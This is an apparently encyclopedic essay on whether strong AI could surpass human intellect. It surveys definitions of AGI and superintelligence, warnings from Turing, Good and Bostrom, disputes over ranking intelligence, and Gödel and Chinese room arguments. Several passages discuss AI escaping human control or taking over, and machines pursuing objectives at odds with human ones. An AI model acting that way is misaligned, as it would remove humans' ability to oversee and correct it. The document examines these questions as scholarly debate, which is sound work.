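# Is it reasonable to worry that strong AI will surpass human intellect?

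## What strong AI means and what the concern claims

Strong AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that could do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person. People have worried almost since the invention of the electronic computer that such machines will surpass human intellect and that humans will then lose control of their own future.

The people who built the field disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. Bengio and Hinton warn of an existential threat, while LeCun does not, according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026)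 also reports Bengio's view. LeCun told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that an AI takeover is science fiction, as Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He was answering, among others, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, who had raised the possibility that AI could escape human control.

### Two senses of strong AI

The term "strong AI" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program thereby explains how people think. He contrasted this with weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories.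 In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, even though the story doesn't mention it, and the program could do the same. Searle accepted that the program could give such answers but denied that it understood the stories, and he devised the Chinese room thought experiment to make the point.

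Searle stipulates that the answers in the thought experiment are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". Because he assumes perfect performance, his argument cannot show that machines can't achieve it. Someone who fully accepts his conclusion can still expect machines to plan, invent and persuade better than any human, while denying that they understand what they are doing.

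The concern therefore depends only on the present sense of strong AI, which is about ability. A program that breaks into a power grid does the same damage whether or not it has a mind. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) lists the prospect of superhuman AI among the field's main debates, and adds that his discussion of them is neutral on whether AI systems truly have intelligence or any other mental property. Searle's question would still matter if some abilities turned out to require real understanding, because machines without it would lack those abilities. But the claim that some abilities require understanding is about performance, and it would need its own evidence.

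### AGI and superintelligence

Writers on strong AI use two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a far higher threshold, which Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, defines as an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field of thought that anyone cares about. A chess program that beats every grandmaster meets neither definition because it can only play chess.

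"Typical" and "most" leave room for argument, and much of the dispute over whether AGI has arrived is about where to set the threshold. Four academics at the University of California San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) tried to define general intelligence in a comment for the journal *Nature*, which Johnson summarised for the university. They say it needs breadth (abilities across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (strong performance within each). It does not need perfection, mastery of everything, or a human way of thinking, because no individual person has the first two and the human brain is only one possible design. They then sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, the next is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the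 highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Few humans reach the top tier, so they do not require it for AGI. Company leaders often require something like it, or perfect reliability, but Chen and colleagues object that these are commercial standards.

A real system does not have to cross any of these lines all at once. It can be far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others, in which case the question of whether it "is" AGI may have no useful answer.

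Bostrom also distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* (2014) explains. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on jobs that split into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot do however long they are given.

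The guide uses the task of finding one fact on the internet to show why the forms differ. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side finish only a little earlier than one. Bostrom says the forms differ in "direct reach", but he thinks they all have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually build the others. If he is right, a critic who accepts that machines will think faster than people but never more deeply has conceded a good deal. That is a big assumption, however. A reader commenting on the guide points out that the number of scientists has grown enormously since 1800 while the number of great discoveries has not kept pace, which suggests that increasing the quantity of thinking may achieve less than one would hope.

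### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the current evidence about strong AI comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units with adjustable connections, that developers train on large amounts of text. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, and an automatic procedure adjusts the connections to improve the predictions. Developers usually then train the model further by reward, reinforcing whatever produced answers that people or automatic checkers scored highly. The finished model produces text, computer code or commands, one fragment at a time. LeCun, as quoted by ThePrint, says that predicting one word after another is all such models can do. That is a fair description of the output, but whether it limits what the output can achieve is disputed.

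An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Usually, a program gives a language model a goal, runs the command the model writes (such as a web search or a file edit), returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. Agents are more directly relevant to the concern than chatbots because their mistakes can take effect before anyone has checked them.

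A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems and compare them with each other, and often with people. Many resemble exams with a hidden answer key. A benchmark score is good evidence of how well a system does those tasks but weaker evidence of its other abilities, particularly if its training text included the questions or close copies of them.

### The concern from Turing to Bostrom

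The mathematician Alan Turing raised the concern on the radio before any of this technology existed, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists the passage as a warning of a possibly rapid takeover. Turing called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote" (quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*, 2015).

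The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, proposed a way machines could surpass human intellect. A capable enough machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, called this an "explosion" and thought it might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965), in the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and said it would be the last invention people need ever make. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also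 guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks prescient now.

People who quote that last line tend to drop its condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good later became more pessimistic. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found, Good, writing in the third person, suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

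Later writers, among them Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005, called Good's intelligence explosion the "singularity". A small research institute made the danger its main focus, and Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its programme in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2014 book turned from forecasting to the engineering problem of how to set the starting conditions so that humanity survives an intelligence explosion. In the same year the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell issued a joint public warning, and the subject has been discussed outside the specialist literature ever since.

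### Four claims that can fail separately

Turing, Good and Bostrom each ran several claims together. They come apart as follows:

1. Human and machine intelligence can be compared, so that "more intelligent than us" means something.
2. Machines can exceed human intelligence.
3. They may do so soon enough to matter for decisions that people make now.
4. Machines that did so would be dangerous.

Any of these claims can be false while the ones before it are true. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but he could still be right about what machines can eventually do. Machines might also overtake people next year and turn out to be as docile as he hoped. "Dangerous" can refer to several distinct and serious harms, including loss of control, extinction, and the mass unemployment that Good, as early as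 1962, expected robots to cause.

Since each claim builds on the earlier ones, the probability that all four are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A person who put each at one half would put the whole at one in sixteen, about 6 percent. So a chain of plausible steps is less probable than it feels. But people take precautions against disasters much less likely than that, and it can be reasonable to worry about something without expecting it to happen.

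The breakdown oversimplifies a little in one respect. A machine might be dangerous because of a few abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing weapons, without being more intelligent than people overall. An objection to the first claim may therefore weaken the fourth less than it seems to.

### Who holds what

The main positions differ in which step of this argument they reject. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, rejects the first. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. A milder form of this view is that human and machine thinking differ so much that we can compare them only on a few criteria, such as speed, novelty, risk and morality.

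Others accept that machine and human intelligence can be compared but deny that machines can surpass humans. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that computation cannot reproduce human mathematical understanding. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons.

A third group expects powerful AI but sees it as gradual or manageable. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity and reject talk of it as a separate species. LeCun has "no doubt" that superintelligence will come, though not through language models, and says machines will want to dominate only if people build that desire into them. According to Park, he also expects step-by-step progress across many fields, with no sudden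 leap to a ruling machine.

Chen and colleagues say that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They separate this claim from any claim about superintelligence, so one can agree with them and still take either side on the danger.

Finally, some people think the concern is well founded. Russell argues that machines more capable than people will be dangerous if they pursue objectives that do not match human ones. Bostrom holds that superintelligence could lead to human extinction or to extremely good outcomes, and that people must work out how to control it before they build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest, arguing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence would kill everyone.

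## Can human and artificial intelligence be ranked on one scale?

Anyone who predicts that machines will become more intelligent than people assumes that the two can be ranked. Critics and defenders of this assumption both rely on conceptual arguments. Experiments alone could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which results would show greater intelligence.

### The ladder and its critics

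In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the version of his essay published in Wired, Kelly (2017) argues that people wrongly picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs, geniuses near the top, and machines climbing past them all. He compares this with the old ladder of evolution, which put fish below mammals and mammals below people, although every species alive today has come through the same three billion years of reproduction. He asks how one would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and nobody has a measurement that would do it. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, but is not very intelligent in other ways. Calculators and search engines each beat people in one dimension. Kelly expects machines to surpass people in many more dimensions, but does not expect any single machine to do everything better.

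Kelly bases that last prediction on an engineering rule: no design can be the best at everything, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. The rule is sound, but the worry is that AI will surpass people, and a general machine could lose to every specialist program and still beat every person. Kelly adds, correctly, that after two centuries of industry no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task, but machines still took over most of the heavy work.

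*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes the objection more precise. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and treats intelligence as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. On this definition, intelligence has a huge number of dimensions. Reducing them to one number requires choosing which types of task to include, how much each type counts, and how to combine the scores, and no fact determines those choices. If one method gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another method that is about as plausible will give it a very different number. Predictions of an intelligence explosion have the same problem, because plotting intelligence against time requires treating it as a single quantity.

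In an invented example, a person scores 60 on each of three abilities, while a machine scores 95 on the first two and 20 on the third. Which of them ranks higher depends on how much weight each ability gets.

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
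| Improved machine | 95 | 95 | 65 | 85 | 77 |

With equal weights, the machine leads 70 to 60. For someone who cares mostly about the third ability, the person leads 60 to 50. The person comes out ahead whenever the third ability carries more than 7/15 of the total weight, about 47 percent. No fact about the person or the machine makes a weight of 40 percent more correct than a weight of 50 percent.

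If the machine's third score rises to 65, the machine leads on each ability separately, and therefore under every possible weighting. This relation, called dominance, requires no weights and doesn't depend on how the testers space out the marks on each scale, as long as a better performance gets a higher mark. So some pairs can be ranked without any arbitrary choice, and Kelly's word "meaningless" fits only the pairs in which each side leads at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant a version of this when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

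In reality there are far more than three abilities, and a machine does not dominate if people stay ahead in even one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as brains and machines are built differently. But a machine can approach dominance gradually. If its third score were 55, the machine would still trail the person on that ability, but the person would rank higher overall only if that ability received more than seven eighths of the weight.

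Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to that definition, because such an intellect would rank above people under most weightings of the different abilities. The criticism applies more to AGI. A system "about as capable as a typical person" would be better at some things and worse at others, so its rank would depend on how much weight each ability is given.

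The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects the idea of superintelligence. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational". People use it to judge particular thoughts and actions, and the judgement depends on the context. Someone weak at mathematics may understand other people very well. Crane concludes that there is no scale running from a bacterium up to a famous philosopher, and therefore no superintelligence. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Evaluative words allow comparisons without a complete ranking. Most people can say that one act is plainly worse than another without ranking every act. And a machine that outperformed people in field after field would fit Bostrom's definition whatever intelligence turned out to be.

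The psychologist Steven Pinker also denies that superintelligence is a coherent concept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who debated him on it, gave the concept a qualified defence. He could not state necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but he could think of things an AI might do that would lead him to call it superintelligent. Pinker can consistently reject the concept while defending the statistical evidence for a general factor in human intelligence, because a factor that summarises how abilities vary together among people need not carry over to machines.

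### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose comparing intelligences by their similarity to human intelligence rather than ranking them on one scale. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles that of typical humans in what it does or how it does it, and "strange" if it doesn't. A dog is more familiar in this sense than an octopus, and they regard AI as the strangest intelligence people have met so far. Its hallmark is a mix of abilities far above and far below the human level in one system.

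Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make these programs mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real about the objects. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody treats them as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a bizarre mistake on one task nor an excellent score on one test, such as an IQ test, shows whether a system is generally intelligent.

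They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls systems of this kind "savant systems". She contrasts them with "strict AGI", a machine that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A savant system exceeds that standard in at least one respect and falls short in others. Chatbots already had this mix of abilities when she wrote, and engineers would have had to weaken their best skills to make them match a normal human. Rejecting a single scale makes the concern more pressing because, she warns, people who expect a humanlike machine to arrive first and signal that superintelligence is coming might be caught off guard.

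Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman" for a different reason. At a machine learning conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks the label hides what people value most about being human and encourages them to think less of their own agency. She agrees with Bengio that building powerful, unreliable systems into critical infrastructure and defence is risky, but says he could make that case without the word.

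Vallor is right about that, since the concern is about what machines can do. But her list mixes consciousness, which may make no difference to performance, with empathy and moral intelligence, which partly consist of doing things such as noticing that a patient is frightened or that an order is wrong. A machine can do these things better or worse than a person whether or not it feels anything.

### Speed, novelty, risk and morality

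Milder critics than Kelly would still compare people and machines on speed, originality, attitudes to risk and morality, but on little else. An observer can assess all four without understanding the thinker. The observer can time a person and a machine on the same job, and can judge whether an idea is new without knowing who or what produced it. Attitudes to risk show in choices between a safe option and a gamble, and in how those choices change as the stakes rise. Morality shows in verdicts on cases and in conduct, though conduct is harder to study.

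The same reasoning, however, allows many more criteria. If observers only need to be able to check the result, they can also compare people and machines on whether a proof is valid, a program runs, or a diagnosis is right. Kelly points out that engineers achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has, and he calls the result "alien flying". But anyone can compare an aircraft with a goose for speed, range and load, so the analogy weakens his argument.

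The list of four also omits the most important differences. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) describes several that follow from how brains and computers are built, and only the first, signal speed, is on the list. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, while signals in a computer move at nearly the speed of light. Computers can connect to one another directly, whereas people can share their thoughts only through language and gesture. Engineers can enlarge or update a machine in ways that are hardly possible with a person. A skill that one machine has learned can be copied to every similar machine, while a surgeon has to train each successor for years. Brains, however, are millions of times more energy-efficient than computers, by the paper's estimate. Copying may matter most, because it turns one capable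 system into as many as the available hardware can run.

Reliability, breadth, the ability to complete a long plan, and the amount of experience needed to learn something new are also missing. A system may be of little use if it is fast but often wrong, or if it produces novel ideas that are mostly worthless.

More is also better on only some of the four criteria. A faster thinker is better, other things being equal, but a greater appetite for risk helps in some situations and is ruinous in others, and moral comparisons require a moral standard. Risk and morality are therefore less useful for judging whether machines are more intelligent than for predicting how a very capable machine would behave. That makes them worth measuring, but the four criteria are a poor list of everything people and machines have in common.

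Korteling and colleagues stress the differences between human and artificial intelligence, but still expect machines to overtake people. They define intelligence as the capacity to realise complex goals, and treat human intelligence as one of many possible general forms. In the near future, they say, AI will in many respects be almost incomparable with people, and this would probably remain so even if AGI arrived. They also think AGI would outclass people in many ways from the moment it existed, because it would have a computer's advantages in data and processing. They conclude that the moment at which machines "match" people would be hard to define meaningfully.

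### A mathematical scale

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, tried to build the scale that these critics think is impossible. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts by informally defining intelligence as how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts, including a person pressing buttons. On each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

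One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a number of rounds and switch. With some imagination, one can put almost any game, exam or job into this form.

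The universal intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, understood as a rule that gives the probability of each next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
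- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, the sum of the weighted rewards over all the environments.

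An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Some weighting like this is unavoidable, because equal positive weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They observe that IQ tests depend on it too. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

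The formula ranks every possible agent, human or machine, on one scale, but its weights are again open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters, so skill at something as complex as running a hospital would barely affect the score.

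A deeper difficulty is that the measure depends on the choice of reference computer. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For many purposes this is harmless, because a change of language alters all lengths by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it matters here. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, however silly, they construct a reference computer that gives a large weight to one environment. That environment gives rewards normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, and none after the agent first breaks it. On that computer, the rule gets close to the highest possible score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, has the maximum score on its own reference computer but can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective",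 though Hutter is one of its two inventors.

The result is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because nobody would seriously choose such a computer. But someone still has to choose one, and Leike and Hutter see no answer in sight as to which reference computer is the natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) deals with this by making the choice of weights a variable in the definition. That amounts to having many scales, which is the same problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival models raise, except that here it has been proved.

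No one can calculate the score, either. It depends on the shortest program for each environment, and finding that program requires knowing which shorter candidates eventually produce the right description and which run for ever. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. Legg and Hutter accepted that any working test would have to approximate the score. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a short account of the same measure, suggests using more tractable measures of complexity for practical tests.

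Dominance also fails to rank agents across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some, because there is always an environment that gives a lower reward for whatever the first agent does differently. One agent can dominate another only on a limited list of tasks. This matters little to the worry about AI surpassing human intellect, since people live in one world and care about a limited list of tasks.

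### General or universal?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that humans do not have general intelligence. Evolution made people very good at what survival required, such as seeing and moving, so these things feel easy. Recognising a friend in a photograph seems much easier to us than multiplying two six-digit numbers, but for computers the multiplication was long the easier task. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, but Goldfeder and colleagues say he is good only by human standards, because it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better.

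Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready, according to which no learning or optimisation method works best on every problem. The assumptions that make a method better on some problems make it worse on others. They add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They infer that a truly general AI is not feasible.

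The no-free-lunch theorem is an argument against an AI that would be good at everything computable, but not against one that would be better than people at everything people do. The theorem averages over all possible problems, including patternless ones that nobody will ever face, and it applies to people too. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for a "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and this closely matches what people who worry about strong AI fear.

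LeCun had made the point about specialisation more bluntly on a podcast, where he said that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he means that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks this is approximately true of human brains and today's large AI models. In response to the chess example, he points out that Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move, and he finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and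 gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a small fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

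Hassabis has a point about what an architecture could learn without limits, as does LeCun about what a brain can do within them. Strong AI would compete with people under such limits, and in that setting LeCun's argument is less comforting than he seems to think. If the best human chess player is poor by any objective standard, the best human scientists, strategists and salespeople may be poor too, and it could be possible to do far better than they do.

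### Chimpanzees and the concern

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Stuart Russell replies to Kelly that a machine might exceed people in all the relevant dimensions of intelligence, and then even Kelly would have to call it smarter. But Russell thinks the reply doesn't need such a strong assumption. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", who survive because humans allow it.

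Russell accepts much of Kelly's premise. He agrees that humans can't all be ranked in strict order of intelligence, and says that comparing AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with the Google search engine is quite meaningless. But he argues that a species can lose control of its future to another species that it still outperforms at something. The chimpanzee case doesn't show which abilities bring control, however. Language and the ability to pass knowledge between generations may have mattered more for humans than individual cleverness. The case also doesn't show that machines would use an advantage as humans did, which Russell argues separately by discussing machines that pursue fixed objectives.

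Without an agreed way to weight different abilities, there is no definite date on which AI becomes "smarter than humans", and two forecasters who name different years may disagree only about the definition. A graph of machine intelligence rising through the levels of mouse, chimpanzee and Einstein also has no defined vertical axis. Forecasts and warnings are better when they name tasks, such as finding flaws in software that protects a power grid or doing the work of an AI researcher. People can check the results of these tasks, and a machine can surpass humans at either one even if minds can't be ranked.

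A machine's uneven abilities can give people some protection. In the invented example, a machine that scores 20 on the third ability may need people for any job where that ability matters, and those people can refuse or notice that something is wrong. The protection lasts only until the score rises or somebody finds a way to do the harm without that ability.

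## Arguments that machines cannot reach human intellect

Several philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists argue that machines will always have some weaknesses, however much computing power engineers add. If any of them is right, machines cannot surpass human intelligence in every area, and nobody needs benchmarks or forecasts to reject the concern that they will.

An argument may show that no machine can copy human thought, either by having a mind or by behaving just as people do. That would be an important result, but it could still be reasonable to worry that AI will surpass human intellect. The worry requires only that machines produce better results than people do, such as better proofs, designs, plans and attacks on computer networks.

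### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In his 1961 paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that the mind is not a machine. The blog essay *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025), which opposes computational theories of mind, ranks this as the most mathematically rigorous argument of its kind.

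The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a computer to check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent formal system F that can express basic arithmetic, some true arithmetical statement has no proof in F. He constructed a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F had a proof of G, F could also prove by calculation that this proof exists. That amounts to proving the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, which means that G is true.

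Lucas's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is the working of some machine. The statements that the machine can prove then form a formal system F.
2. F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own statement G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and so is not that machine.

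Since F could be any machine, Lucas concluded that the mind is not a machine. Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and suggested that undiscovered physics, in particular the collapse of quantum states inside neurons, might explain what the mind has that machines lack. Other scientists doubt that such states could last long enough in the brain to affect how neurons fire.

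The fourth step is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So the mathematician has an advantage over the machine only if she can establish the consistency of the whole system that describes her own reasoning, which nobody has done. People are not very good at judging the consistency of even much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years setting out axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in a few lines.

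Penrose later replied that mathematicians can at least trust the methods they regard as beyond doubt. But a consistent reasoner described by F could not prove that its own methods are trustworthy, so Penrose assumes that people are an exception, which is what the argument was meant to show. Critics also offer the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas is less intelligent.

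The second step also assumes that the machine never errs. Turing observed in 1947 that theorems of this sort do not limit a machine that can make mistakes. Such a machine can assert G, as people do. Language models make mistakes, so the assumption does not hold for them.

If Lucas and Penrose were right, no machine could exactly copy an ideal mathematician, and each consistent machine would be unable to prove some statement that people could establish. But a stronger machine could prove that statement. Nearly all published theorems also have proofs in standard formal systems, so nothing in Gödel's work prevents a machine from finding those proofs before people do. AI systems solved several long-open problems in 2026, contrary to any prediction from this argument that machines would fail at mathematical research.

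### The Chinese room

Searle drew a narrower conclusion from his Chinese room thought experiment than many people who cite it do. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book that identifies the symbols only by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers, without knowing that the symbols are questions. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

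In his chapter *Can Computers Think?*, Searle argues that no program is sufficient, by itself, for a mind. A program consists entirely of syntax, his term for formal rules for handling symbols. Minds have semantics, meaning that thoughts are about things, such as Kansas City or a cold beer, and he holds that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He adds the premise that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He accepts that an artificial machine could think, and says that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person presumably would.

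Most of the dispute is about the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which Searle considers a conceptual truth. Some critics answer that the man is only one component and that the whole system, including the baskets and rule book, understands Chinese. Searle says the whole system has no more way to get from symbols to meanings than the man does. Other critics propose putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle imagines himself inside the robot's skull, where he receives a symbol whenever the robot picks up a hamburger but has no idea where the symbol came from or what it means. Both answers restate the premise more than they support it. No single neuron understands Chinese either, so a component's ignorance is weak evidence that the whole doesn't understand. But the critics have not explained how the whole comes to understand anything, and the thought experiment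 probably leaves open whether syntax is sufficient for semantics.

The concern does not depend on whether Searle's argument succeeds, because he assumes from the start that the computer performs perfectly. In *Can Computers Think?* he expects computers to become much better at simulating human behaviour. His argument, if sound, shows that programming alone cannot make a mind, but it allows for computers that copy what people do or outdo them, so no achievement of recent AI refutes it.

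### Bishop's humanity gap

J. Mark Bishop, an AI researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London, tries in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* to derive a limit on machine performance from arguments like Searle's. He was answering Stephen Hawking's warning of December 2014 that AI would redesign itself at an increasing rate and supersede humans. Bishop holds that computers lack understanding, for Searle's reason, and mathematical insight, for Penrose's. He also holds that they lack consciousness, based on his own argument, called Dancing with Pixies.

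Bishop argues that running a program is not enough to make a machine conscious. The argument starts with a robot that supposedly has conscious sensations because its computer runs a certain program. During any one run, the computer passes through a series of states. A cup of tea also passes through a series of physical states, and one can draw up a table that pairs each with a state of the computer. Under that table, the tea has carried out the same computation. If the computation were enough for consciousness, the tea would be conscious too, and so would everything else, countless times over. Bishop finds this absurd.

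An obvious objection is that the table, rather than the tea, does the computing. The robot would have responded differently to a different input, while the tea would not. Bishop anticipates this by limiting his claim to a single run on a single input, where it is hard to see how something the robot never did could affect what it felt. This is a legitimate puzzle for theories of consciousness. But the argument's conclusion is about sensation, and a robot without sensations can still beat people at games, outwit them or physically harm them.

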